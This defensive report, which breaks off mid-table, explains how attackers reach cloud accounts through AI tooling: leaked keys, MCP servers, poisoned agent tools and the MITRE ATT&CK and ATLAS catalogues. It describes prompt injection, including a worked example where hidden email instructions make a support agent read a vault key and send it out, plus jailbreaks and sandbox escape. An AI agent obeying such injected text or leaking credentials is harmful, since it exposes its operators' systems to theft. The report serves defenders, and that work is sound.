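# How attackers gain initial and privileged access to cloud systems through AI tools

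## Accounts, keys and AI agents: what an attacker is trying to obtain

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and calling tools until it has completed a task. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, running a command or querying a database. Companies connect agents to the cloud accounts where they store data and run software. Each connection requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that identifies the sender of a request. AI tooling is the software around the model, including agents, the servers that offer them tools and the gateways that forward their requests to model providers.

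Attackers try to obtain those credentials or to make the software that holds them act on the attackers' behalf. Some search for keys leaked in public files. Others find AI services that don't require a login, abuse access that a user once gave to a connected application, hide instructions in text that an agent will read, or publish tools containing harmful code. All of these routes lead to requests that the victim's cloud account accepts as genuine, so this section first explains how cloud accounts accept or refuse requests.

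### How a cloud account decides who may do what

Every operation in a cloud account, from opening a file to creating a user, is a request over the network. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, credentials establish who sent the request, and policies determine whether that identity may carry it out. A policy specifies which actions an identity may take, on which resources and under what conditions, if any.

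AWS (2025) describes how its enforcement code applies these rules. The code denies any request that no policy explicitly allows, except those from the root user, who owns the account and has full access. It first looks for a rule that explicitly denies the request, which overrides any rule that allows it. It then checks the limits that the customer's wider organisation has set for the account, the permissions attached to the resource and to the identity, and finally any limit on that identity's permissions or on its current session. These checks do not establish who is using the credential, so a thief with a stolen key gets the same access as its owner unless a policy sets a condition the thief cannot meet, such as a particular network address.

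Identities belong either to people or to machines. Microsoft's term for an identity that software uses to authenticate itself to other systems is workload identity. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud, this software acts through a service principal, which is the local record of an application in one customer's directory. A managed identity is a type of service principal whose credentials developers never have to handle. It works only inside Azure, and Microsoft recommends an ordinary service principal where a managed identity is not possible. The nearest equivalent on AWS is the role, which AWS defines as a set of permissions that any trusted entity can take on for a task. For example, a virtual machine might have a role that only lets it read one storage bucket (a container for files).

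AI agents are machine identities and share the weaknesses of other machine identities. Microsoft points out that a person typically uses one identity for many resources, whereas a program may hold several credentials and must store them all somewhere. It adds that companies struggle to track when a machine identity was created or when it should be retired. A program also cannot approve a prompt on a phone, so the multi-factor authentication that protects many human logins rarely protects a machine's key.

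The credentials themselves differ in how long they last and how much they open.

An API key is a string that a program sends, or uses to sign its requests, to show which account it acts for. AWS's version, the access key, does not expire, so a copy works until somebody disables it. Language model providers also issue API keys, which let the holder use the provider's service and run up charges there but give no access to the customer's cloud account.

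A session token is temporary. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* (identity and access management), AWS generates such credentials on request and they last from a few minutes to several hours, which limits the damage from the theft of one copy. But when a virtual machine has a role, every application on that machine can get the role's temporary credentials, so an attacker who can run code there can fetch new ones as the old ones expire. AWS still advises customers to attach roles to their machines instead of storing long-term keys on them. This advice is sound because a temporary credential that ends up in a log or a public file soon stops working.

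An OAuth grant lets an application act in someone's account without that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server issues the printing service an access token with a defined scope (what the service may touch) and lifetime. It may also issue a refresh token, which the application uses to get new access tokens after the old one expires. The user can withdraw one application's access without changing her password. However, a refresh token is a long-lived credential held by a third party, so its security depends on how well that party stores it.

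A secrets vault is a service that stores credentials and releases them to identities with the right permission. On AWS, permission policies control which users and services may read which secrets. A vault helps by keeping keys out of source code and configuration files, but an identity that may read the whole vault effectively holds every key in it. A credential's reach therefore includes both its own permissions and those of any keys it can retrieve.

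### One intrusion, from first access to administrator

Initial access, or a foothold, is the first point at which an attacker can act inside a target's systems. Privileged access is permission to do what ordinary accounts cannot, such as reading all secrets, creating accounts or changing permissions. Privilege escalation is the step from initial to privileged access, in which the attacker gains permissions the foothold did not include.

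In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe an attack on an AWS customer that shows all three. Their employer, the cloud security company Sysdig, observed it on 28 November 2025. The attacker found working access keys in storage buckets that the victim had left public. The keys belonged to an account that the victim had probably set up to automate work with Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted language models. The account had no administrator rights, but it had broad read access to the victim's environment and could change the code of cloud functions, small programs that the platform runs on demand.

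The attacker first tried and failed to take on roles whose names suggested administrative power. But one of the existing functions ran with an administrator's role, so anyone who could change its code could make it do anything that role permitted. The attacker rewrote the code three times until it returned new access keys for an administrator's account. Brucato and Clark report that the whole sequence, from stolen credentials to the successful run of the function, took eight minutes.

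With those keys the attacker created a new user with full administrative rights, took over existing accounts by issuing new keys for them, and read the secrets vault, logs, source code and stored files. The operation used 19 identities, so closing one would not have ended it. The attacker also ran language models at the victim's expense and started a machine for AI computation that cost $32.77 an hour, then shut it down five minutes later. Brucato and Clark could not establish why.

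The attacker could escalate because the leaked account was allowed to edit functions, and one of those functions had far broader permissions than the account. Changing either setting would have closed this path, though the leaked key would still have exposed a good deal of data.

Sometimes the first credential an attacker steals already gives privileged access. On 19 March 2026, attackers used a compromised version of Trivy, a widely used security scanner, to steal an AWS key belonging to the European Commission. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, reports that the key carried management rights over other Commission accounts. The Commission's security staff detected the breach on 24 March, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026). OODA Loop's *European Commission Confirms Data Breach Linked to Trivy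 Supply Chain Attack* puts the loss at more than 300 gigabytes of data, tied to the websites of 71 clients. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) lists this method under both initial access and privilege escalation because a valid account can serve an attacker at several stages.

### The parts of AI tooling and the credentials they hold

An agent needs cloud credentials only if it uses tools as well as producing text. Most tool connections now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate servers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP is appealing because connecting M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N separate integrations, and a common protocol removes the need to build one for each pair.

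Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a system made up of a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user runs, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code. For each server that the user connects, the host creates one client, which communicates only with that server. The server is a program that offers tools and data, and it may run on the user's own machine or as a remote service. When a user's request requires a tool, the model selects one and the host passes the call through the matching client to the server. The server does the work and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's context.

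MCP's design keeps the full conversation with the host, and no server should be able to see into another. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) traces the limit of this separation to the protocol's basic structure, in which tool descriptions and results from every server enter the same context as the user's instructions, in the same natural language. The model cannot reliably distinguish them from those instructions, so text from one server can affect what the model requests from another.

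Where the credentials are kept depends on how the client connects to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional, so a server can accept requests from anyone who can connect to it and still comply with the protocol. A server on the user's own machine normally reads its credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Li and colleagues add that local servers may run with the user's own system access, which would let them read far more than the keys intended for them.

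When a remote server uses authorization, the client obtains an OAuth access token, and often a refresh token, and sends the access token with every request. The server must check that the token was issued for it and must not pass it on. These rules stop one server from reusing a token at another, so a server that calls a further service, such as a customer database, needs a separate credential for it. Remote servers typically serve many clients, so one server can accumulate credentials for many users.

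An agent's permissions can grow during a long task. If a client needs more than its token allows, it asks for a new one with the extra scope, and the specification calls for it to include everything it had requested before. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, explains that agents may work for long periods across several systems and need further privileges. A client that started with permission to read files may therefore have permission to write them by the end of the week. Arcade, a vendor of agent tooling, tells developers to store an access token and a refresh token for each user and each issuing server, and to encrypt them.

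Two more parts, the model gateway and the agent dashboard, are outside the protocol. A model gateway receives an organisation's requests to language models and forwards them with the providers' keys, so individual teams never handle those keys. An agent dashboard is the web page where staff configure agents, connect them to services and read their past conversations. Products store credentials in different ways, and the table shows the usual arrangement.

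| Part | Credentials it holds | Where it usually keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Session credentials for its cloud role, or a long-term key; tokens for mail, tickets or code | Memory, environment settings, configuration files |
| Tool inside the agent | None of its own; it uses the agent's | The agent's process |
| MCP host | Settings for each server, often with keys for local ones | Configuration files on the user's machine |
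| MCP client | Access token and refresh token for one server | The host's token store |
| MCP server | Credentials for the service behind it | Environment settings if local; a database or vault if remote |
| Model gateway | Keys for every model provider the organisation uses | Configuration, environment settings or a database |
| Agent dashboard | Keys and tokens for the agents it manages; staff login sessions | Its own database |

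### Attackers who use AI, and attackers who enter through it

In the attacks covered here, the attacker gets in through the victim's own AI tools and may use only basic software, such as a text editor. Press coverage often groups these with a different kind of attack, in which the attacker uses a language model to write code or explore a network faster and the victim may not use AI at all.

The Sysdig case belongs mainly to the first kind. Brucato and Clark infer that the attacker used a language model because code with thorough comments and error handling appeared within minutes, the attacker tried to enter accounts whose numbers were simply ascending or descending digits, and a script referred to a code repository that does not exist. The inference is plausible but circumstantial, and Sysdig sells products that detect such attacks. The case also partly fits the second kind, because the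 attacker searched for bucket names typical of AI tools, and the public buckets with such names held reference data for the victim's AI models.

Li and colleagues report a clearer example of entry through AI tooling, a July 2026 campaign that spread through Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users add to an agent. The campaign collected cloud credentials and other keys from developers' computers and from the machines that build their software. The packages were installed more than 1.7 million times before the campaign was disrupted, but the attackers may have gained far fewer working credentials.

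An intruder who works quickly can use a short-lived session token to gain administrator rights. If the token expires after an hour, an intruder who needs a day to find a path to those rights will run out of time, but one who needs eight minutes can finish. A security team that reviews its logs each morning will learn of the faster intrusion only after it is over. This is true whether or not a language model made the intruder faster.

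### An invented firm

All the worked examples use the same invented firm. Its support agent reads inbound mail and tickets, so anyone with the firm's address can send it text. Its coding agent runs on developers' laptops, alongside any keys the developers have saved, and in the build pipeline, the automated system that tests and releases the firm's software. Its model gateway stores the keys for three model providers.

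The firm's cloud account has 12 storage buckets and a vault of 30 secrets. Four of those secrets are cloud keys, and each gives access to ten more resources. The support agent needs only one bucket to do its job, but its role can read all 12 buckets and all 30 secrets. Somebody set up the role in a hurry with general read permission, much like the account whose keys leaked in the Sysdig case.

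## How MITRE's two catalogues classify the ways in

Defenders need common names for attackers' methods so that they can compare incidents. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes two catalogues of them. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Incident reports often cite the catalogues' entry numbers, so a reader can look up a method and see what else attackers do with it.

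### What the entries record

ATT&CK arranges attackers' behaviour in columns, one for each tactic, which is a goal such as Initial Access or Credential Access. Each column lists techniques, the methods attackers use to reach that goal. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. For example, Valid Accounts (T1078), the use of an existing account in the victim's systems, has four sub-techniques, including one for cloud accounts. ExecutiveBiz's *MITRE Launches ATT&CK Advisory Council* (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base built on real-world observations, so a method that only researchers have tried would not normally qualify.

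A technique that serves several goals appears in several columns. Valid Accounts, for example, appears under Initial Access, Persistence (keeping access over time), Privilege Escalation and Stealth. The columns run roughly from the start of an intrusion to its end, but Rees warns students in the free training page *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* not to read them as a timeline, because attackers skip columns and return to earlier ones.

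Both catalogues also list mitigations, which are defensive measures linked to the techniques they limit. ATLAS adds case studies that break each attack into numbered steps and assign a technique and a tactic to every step. Some describe crimes and others describe experiments by security researchers, so a case study alone does not prove that criminals use a method.

MITRE released the current version of ATT&CK, v20, on 13 October 2026. Its Enterprise matrix, which covers companies' computers and cloud accounts, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces AI-focused techniques in that matrix. Two of them concern prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. Rees lists them as Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), where the text is in something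 the model reads during its work, and Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), where the attacker addresses the model. The security reporter 三村 (2026) writes in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that v20 also covers AI agents that carry data out of a victim's systems.

These entries are a change from the previous version. A copy of that version at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense mentions prompt injection in passing, in an entry about invisible text characters.

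### How ATLAS relates to ATT&CK

MITRE created ATLAS because traditional models do not fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 66 techniques in October 2025 and 84 a month later, and MITRE's data file for July 2026, *ATLAS* (2026), has about 100. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

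The July ATLAS file has 16 tactics, and 14 of them link to an ATT&CK tactic with the same purpose. The other two are AI Model Access (getting some way to query or inspect a model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack on a particular model). Many techniques also link to ATT&CK. Escape to Host, for example, is in both catalogues, while AI Agent Tool Poisoning is only in ATLAS.

Initial Access means getting into the AI system in ATLAS, but getting into the victim's network in ATT&CK. If an agent can read the cloud vault, an attacker may reach the agent well before making any request to the cloud account.

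The catalogues also no longer match in places. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK v19 split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but the July ATLAS file still uses Defense Evasion. The same file links both its entry for exploiting a flaw to steal credentials and its entry for exploiting one to evade defences to T1211. In ATT&CK v20, T1211 is Exploitation for Stealth, and the credential version is T1212. Anyone who joins the two catalogues automatically will therefore mislabel some credential theft as stealth.

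### What the maturity grades mean

ATLAS gives each technique a maturity grade that shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means research indicates the technique can work, "Demonstrated" means someone has carried it out in a realistic test, and "Realized" means attackers have used it against a real target. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by grade, so defenders can separate emerging threats from mature ones.

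In its entry for tool poisoning, MITRE grades altering a tool's code as Realized, altering its description as Demonstrated and altering its responses as Feasible. It gives the parent technique the highest of these grades. For the Realized grade, MITRE cites one case, a malicious tool for the email service Postmark.

A grade shows whether something has happened, not how often. A technique with one known victim can have the same grade as one that criminals use every day. A grade of Feasible doesn't make a method safe to ignore, since an attacker who controls a tool's code can easily change its responses too.

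### The ATLAS entries that concern AI tooling

ATLAS lists seven techniques under Initial Access. Five of them bear directly on AI tooling:

- Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) covers the use of a stolen or leaked credential.
- Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) covers attacks on a service that the attacker can reach from the internet.
- AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) covers harmful software, data, models and agent tools that the victim takes in from outside.
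- Phishing (AML.T0052) covers deceptive messages to people, including ones with AI-generated voices or video.
- Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) covers the delivery of an attacker's text to a place from which the AI system will read it, such as a mailbox.

The other two are Evade AI Model, which covers fooling a model's judgement, for example in a face check, and Drive-by Compromise, which covers attacking people through the websites they visit.

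Seven techniques also appear under Credential Access. Attackers may find unsecured keys in files (AML.T0055), take them from an agent's configuration (AML.T0083) or extract them from a computer's operating system (AML.T0090). They may search for secrets in documents that a company has connected to a model (AML.T0082) or get an agent to fetch secrets with its own tools (AML.T0098). They may also exploit a software flaw to collect credentials (AML.T0106) or steal web session cookies (AML.T0113), the tokens that keep a user logged in to a site. MITRE grades these last two as Demonstrated. It added the cookie entry in June 2026 and lists agent consoles, support platforms and model dashboards among the things a stolen cookie can open.

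Several of these entries are recent. MITRE added the entry on agent configuration in October 2025, according to its *Updates* (2025), a list of changes to ATLAS. The same release renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation.

ATLAS lists four techniques under Privilege Escalation. Valid Accounts appears again because a second stolen account may have more privileges than the first. AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) is included because an agent's tools can reach systems that the attacker cannot. LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) means getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Escape to Host (AML.T0105), which MITRE grades as Demonstrated, means breaking out of an isolated environment into the machine that runs it. An attacker can do this by changing an agent's settings so that its tools run outside the sandbox. None of the 13 techniques under Privilege Escalation in ATT&CK v20 is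 specific to AI.

A defender who looks only at the Initial Access column of ATLAS will overlook several relevant entries. MITRE files prompt injection under Execution, the tactic for running an attacker's code or commands, and tool poisoning under Persistence. It files the "rug pull", in which a publisher wins users with a harmless tool and then sends them a malicious update, under Defense Evasion, although the entry's description mentions initial access. The takeover of an agent on a user's computer is under Impact, the tactic for damage at the end of an attack. For the invented firm, whose coding agent runs on laptops beside developers' saved keys, such a takeover could be the first step in an attack on the cloud account.

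### The ways in, side by side

The table matches each way in to the nearest entries in the two catalogues. The fourth column gives an ATLAS grade or lists cases that show the method in use.

| Way in | ATT&CK v20 | ATLAS, July 2026 | Maturity | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked or stolen credentials | Valid Accounts (T1078) | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) | Real attacks, including the Sysdig and European Commission cases | A working credential that the attacker can obtain, and no policy that blocks its use from elsewhere |
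| AI service open to the internet | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190) or External Remote Services (T1133) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Demonstrated, for flaws that expose credentials (AML.T0106) | A service that strangers can reach and that has no login or has an unpatched flaw |
| Delegated access | Trusted Relationship (T1199) | No entry of its own under Initial Access | No grade | A connected application whose access the attacker can steal or misuse |
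| Hidden instructions | Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Prompt Infiltration (AML.T0093), then LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Researchers' experiments in two ATLAS case studies | An agent that reads outsiders' text and has tools worth misusing |
| Malicious or altered tool | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), then AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | Realized | A user who installs or updates the tool |

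An attack can fit more than one row. The thieves who broke into the European Commission's cloud account got their key from a compromised security scanner (supply chain compromise) and then used it to get in (valid accounts).

### One email, classified twice

Suppose an attacker emails the invented firm's support address and hides instructions in the message. The support agent follows them, reads a cloud key from the vault and sends it to the attacker, who then uses it. An analyst could classify the attack like this:

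| Step | ATT&CK v20 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The email arrives in the support mailbox | No exact entry; Phishing (T1566) is the closest | Initial Access: Prompt Infiltration (AML.T0093) |
| 2. The agent reads the email and follows its instructions | Execution: Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Execution: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) |
| 3. The agent reads a cloud key from the vault | Credential Access: Credentials from Password Stores (T1555) | Credential Access: AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (AML.T0098) |
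| 4. The agent sends the key to the attacker | Exfiltration: the v20 entry on AI agents | Exfiltration: Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |
| 5. The attacker uses the key in the cloud account | Valid Accounts (T1078), under any of its four tactics | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), as Initial Access or Privilege Escalation |

It is hard to say which step gave the attacker initial access. A foothold has to let the attacker act, which points to step 2, because an email achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. ATLAS, however, puts Initial Access at step 1. In ATT&CK, phishing means deceiving a person, and this email deceives only software. An analyst who rejects Phishing for that reason will find no Initial Access entry until step 5, when the attacker already has the key. MITRE's *Indirect*, the ATLAS definition of indirect prompt injection, says that an adversary may use the technique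 to gain a foothold, yet ATLAS lists it only under Execution. A company that counts incidents by tactic could therefore record this one as either a hostile email or a stolen key.

Step 3 raises a similar problem with privilege escalation. The agent's role already had permission to read the vault, so nobody's permissions changed and the cloud account's logs would show an authorised request. But the attacker, who before could only send email, can now read secrets. I would call this escalation, because the attacker's abilities are what matter to the firm.

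MITRE's own practice does little to clarify when a technique counts as privilege escalation. One ATLAS case study concerns Claude Code Action, an Anthropic agent that responds to events on the code-hosting site GitHub. Researchers put instructions in GitHub content, and the agent followed them and disclosed an API key from its own environment. MITRE divides the experiment into 11 steps and assigns none to Privilege Escalation, although two steps use LLM Jailbreak and AI Agent Tool Invocation, which ATLAS also lists under that tactic.

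The analyst must also decide whether a tool was itself malicious or compromised, which MITRE requires for tool poisoning. In the invented case, the mail tool worked properly and passed on a hostile message, so MITRE excludes it. If the attacker had instead altered the mail tool to insert the same instructions, the classification would change, even though the text reaching the model could be identical. The remedy would also change, because removing the tool would end that attack but not the original one.

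### Whether the catalogues miss agents

Much of what ATLAS covers on agents is recent, so criticism based on an older release can be out of date. MITRE added Command and Control, the tactic of directing compromised systems, in April 2024. It added Lateral Movement, the tactic of moving from one system to another inside the victim's environment, in October 2025. In describing Lateral Movement, MITRE singles out AI agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

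MITRE created its entry for tool poisoning only on 30 March 2026. Last Week in AI (2026), an unsigned news digest, reports that ATLAS had an entry for publishing a poisoned agent tool by February. That entry covers the attacker's preparation, while the newer one covers what happens once an agent uses the tool.

Anthropic has criticised ATT&CK rather than ATLAS. Its *attack navigator* maps onto ATT&CK the activity of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports Anthropic's conclusion that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. The least skilled of these attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques was a poor indicator of the threat an attacker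 posed.

That study concerns attackers who use AI, whether or not their victims do, and it predates v20. Even new entries would not fully answer it, because the catalogues list the steps of an attack but not its speed. The eight-minute Sysdig intrusion can have the same classification as one that takes eight days.

Other gaps do concern AI tooling as a way in. ATLAS has no Initial Access entry for access that a user has delegated to a connected application. An analyst can classify a stolen token under Valid Accounts, but that label doesn't show that the token came from another company. ATLAS also has no technique for forged messages between agents, which matters where one agent acts on another's requests.

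A third gap is that the catalogues have no technique for a mistake the victim made earlier, because their purpose is to describe what attackers do. The invented firm, for example, gave its support agent access to 30 secrets when the agent needed none. ATLAS deals with such mistakes through its mitigations, but an analyst who records only the attacker's steps will leave out the firm's decision to grant that access, which did most to make the attack serious.

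The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, listing risks that developers should design against. Five of them correspond fairly closely to methods in ATLAS: hijacking an agent's goal, misusing its tools, compromising its supply chain, making it run unexpected code and poisoning its memory. Two others cover the abuse of identity and privilege, which would include the support agent's excessive role, and insecure communication between agents. The remaining three are failures that cascade from one agent to others, people's misplaced trust in agents, and rogue agents that depart from their intended behaviour.

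The OWASP list is less useful for recording incidents. It has no tactics to show how far an intruder got, and its categories overlap, so the attack on the support agent would fall under goal hijacking, tool misuse and identity abuse at once. The list suits a team reviewing an agent before launch, while ATT&CK and ATLAS are better for reconstructing an intrusion afterwards. ATT&CK is also still needed for the later steps, because once the attacker has the cloud key, the rest of the intrusion may not involve AI.

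## Leaked and stolen credentials

An attacker with a working credential does not need to find a software flaw or deceive anyone, because the cloud account accepts the attacker's requests as the owner's. The logs record a successful sign-in, so alarms that look for repeated failures do not go off.

Microsoft attributes an October 2026 campaign to Storm-0940, a group that it considers aligned with the Chinese state. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed, and lockouts stopped almost 98 per cent of them.

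The group also had credentials for several cloud applications of ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms. It used four of these to sign in to customers' accounts more than 200 times in under four minutes, without any user having to log in. Huntress, a security firm, found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 customer directories, and successful sign-ins in more than 300. It was unclear at the time how the group had obtained the credentials.

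Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers, found in its *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026) that valid accounts and credential abuse played a part in every case it reviewed where an attacker got past the edge of a cloud environment. The review discusses only 18 examples, which the company's analysts chose from events published over the previous year. At least one is not an intrusion but a flaw in the file picker of Microsoft's OneDrive.

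The finding also concerns how attackers gained further access, which may differ from how they first got in. Recorded Future reports that initial access often comes through vulnerable or badly configured internet-facing services, as well as through stolen credentials. An attacker who breaks into an unpatched server and finds a key there would therefore still be counted in the finding. The review is good evidence that intruders need credentials to get far, but weaker evidence that leaked credentials are the most common way in.

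### Where AI tooling leaves secrets

A developer who connects an agent to a database, a mailbox and a cloud account has to give it a credential for each. Many developers keep these in plain text on the computer where the agent runs. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked secrets, lists the usual places: environment files, the folder where AWS's command-line program saves its keys, the history of typed commands, and MCP configuration files, which specify the tool servers an AI application should use. It also mentions quickstart guides with instructions to paste in credentials.

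MCP configuration files become public when a developer uploads a project folder without checking its contents. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them, about 9 per cent, were valid.

Most leaked secrets are still in ordinary code and settings, not MCP files. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a sponsored article by a GitGuardian employee. The number found in MCP files is less than a thousandth of that, though the two counts may cover different periods.

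GitHub also preserves each project as it stood at every commit, or saved set of changes. If a developer uploads a key and deletes it in the next commit, the key remains in the earlier one, which anyone can open if the project is public. The key also keeps working until somebody revokes it by telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it, and often nobody does. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked.

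A company's key may leak through a project the company doesn't own. Developers often keep personal projects on their work computers and can easily copy a setting from a work project into a personal one. A company that scans only its own repositories will miss those leaks.

Attackers also look for credentials in notebooks, where data scientists and AI developers keep code together with its output, so a key printed during a test stays in the saved file. Amazon's researchers found attackers' agents searching notebooks, repositories, software packages and container images (packaged copies of a program and everything it needs to run), according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

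### Why thieves now look there

Credential-stealing programs have traditionally searched infected computers for passwords and browser data. In September 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the operators of these programs had also begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

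Google attributes many of the attacks on developers and their AI assistants to TeamPCP, a group that steals for money. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the group compromises packages on the public sites where developers download software, and that the altered packages install a program that collects credentials. The group then sells the credentials or works with extortion gangs. Its current program, DUSTMAKER, in use since April 2026, is designed to run in build pipelines. Unlike the group's earlier program, it also tampers with the workspaces of AI assistants.

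Attackers can also use an AI assistant on a developer's computer to search for credentials. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes an earlier case in which attackers pushed malicious updates to nx and other popular packages. When installed, the updates ran a script that looked for sensitive files and checked whether the computer had a command-line agent for Claude, Gemini or Amazon's Q. Such agents are trusted programs that the developer has already installed, so the attackers did not need to bring their own search tool. They stole thousands of developers' credentials.

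Money is another motive for stealing credentials. Leading AI models and the computers that run them are expensive, and a thief with someone else's key can use them at the owner's expense, with the activity appearing to be the owner's. Google found that the average advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both grew. These are asking prices, so they may overstate what buyers paid. But if the price rose even as the number of sellers grew, demand probably grew faster than supply.

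An attacker obtained a model provider key belonging to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000.

Attackers can also use stolen keys to run AI agents that search for more keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon found attackers pooling stolen keys for this purpose.

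### Agents that collect credentials in bulk

Google's September account describes a campaign in which AI agents did most of the work. The attacker, who probably wanted money, had already gained access to one organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instruction files to build a system of several agents, and ran it from inside the victim's environment, so the system's requests to other organisations came from a legitimate company's network addresses.

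The agents managed scanning for vulnerable systems, collected credentials, solved technical problems as they came up and changed network addresses, all without manual intervention. The campaign took less than six hours to plan, build and run, and it compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

GTIG separately discovered a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It hosted a system for automated reconnaissance and managing stolen credentials, and it contained more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. We can't tell from this total how many of the keys still worked or how many organisations they came from.

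The six-hour campaign began with access to a cloud environment and found its next victims by scanning, so it is evidence of how quickly attackers can collect credentials, but tells us little about keys that developers leak by accident. CyberInsider notes that Google has not seen attackers run agents that discover previously unknown flaws and exploit them against real targets from start to finish. Attackers' agents instead coordinate established tools and make tactical decisions with much less human involvement.

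### ARTEX

The best-documented software of this type is ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. The code disappeared from GitHub in October, but other people's copies remained. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership in November and began to sell a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks. Infrawatch, another security company, found more than 130 variants of ARTEX in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

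An operator gives ARTEX a target and a goal. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, a Japanese summary of Microsoft's analysis, explains what follows:

1. One model divides the goal into objectives that the system can verify.
2. A planner agent reads a shared record of everything the system has discovered and issues short tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with a command line and standard security tools, and add what they find to the record.
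4. Each addition prompts the planner to choose the next step, and the cycle continues until the agents reach the goal or a set limit.
5. A reporter agent writes up the confirmed results.

ARTEX works with any language model, including models altered to stop them refusing requests. Its operator can load keys for several model providers, and the software switches to another when one runs out of quota. Its users can therefore use stolen AI keys immediately.

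Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that abused the ARTEX framework to speed up their existing work. They include Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage group known for breaking into American telecommunications companies, and two groups tied to North Korea. Microsoft's researchers concluded that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

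By default, ARTEX does not try to hide its activity. It sends bursts of varied requests, retries quickly and moves between attack stages faster than a person could. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that such frameworks generally behave this way and said they "trade stealth for speed", but warned that later ones may be quieter.

This noise gives the victim little warning when the attack starts with a leaked credential. The agent searches GitHub, which the victim does not run, so the victim's logs contain no sign of the attack until the first successful sign-in.

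### From a search to a key vault in five minutes

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (5 November 2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Agents then acted as those applications inside the victims' directories.

The secrets in question are client secrets. A client secret is a password that an application uses to prove its identity to Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing identities. Whoever presents it can sign in as the application's service principal, with all the permissions that the customer has given the application. In one case, the events ran as follows:

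| When | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Start | Began to search public GitHub repositories for client secrets |
| In the next few minutes | Found a leaked secret that still worked and used it to sign in to Entra ID as a service principal |
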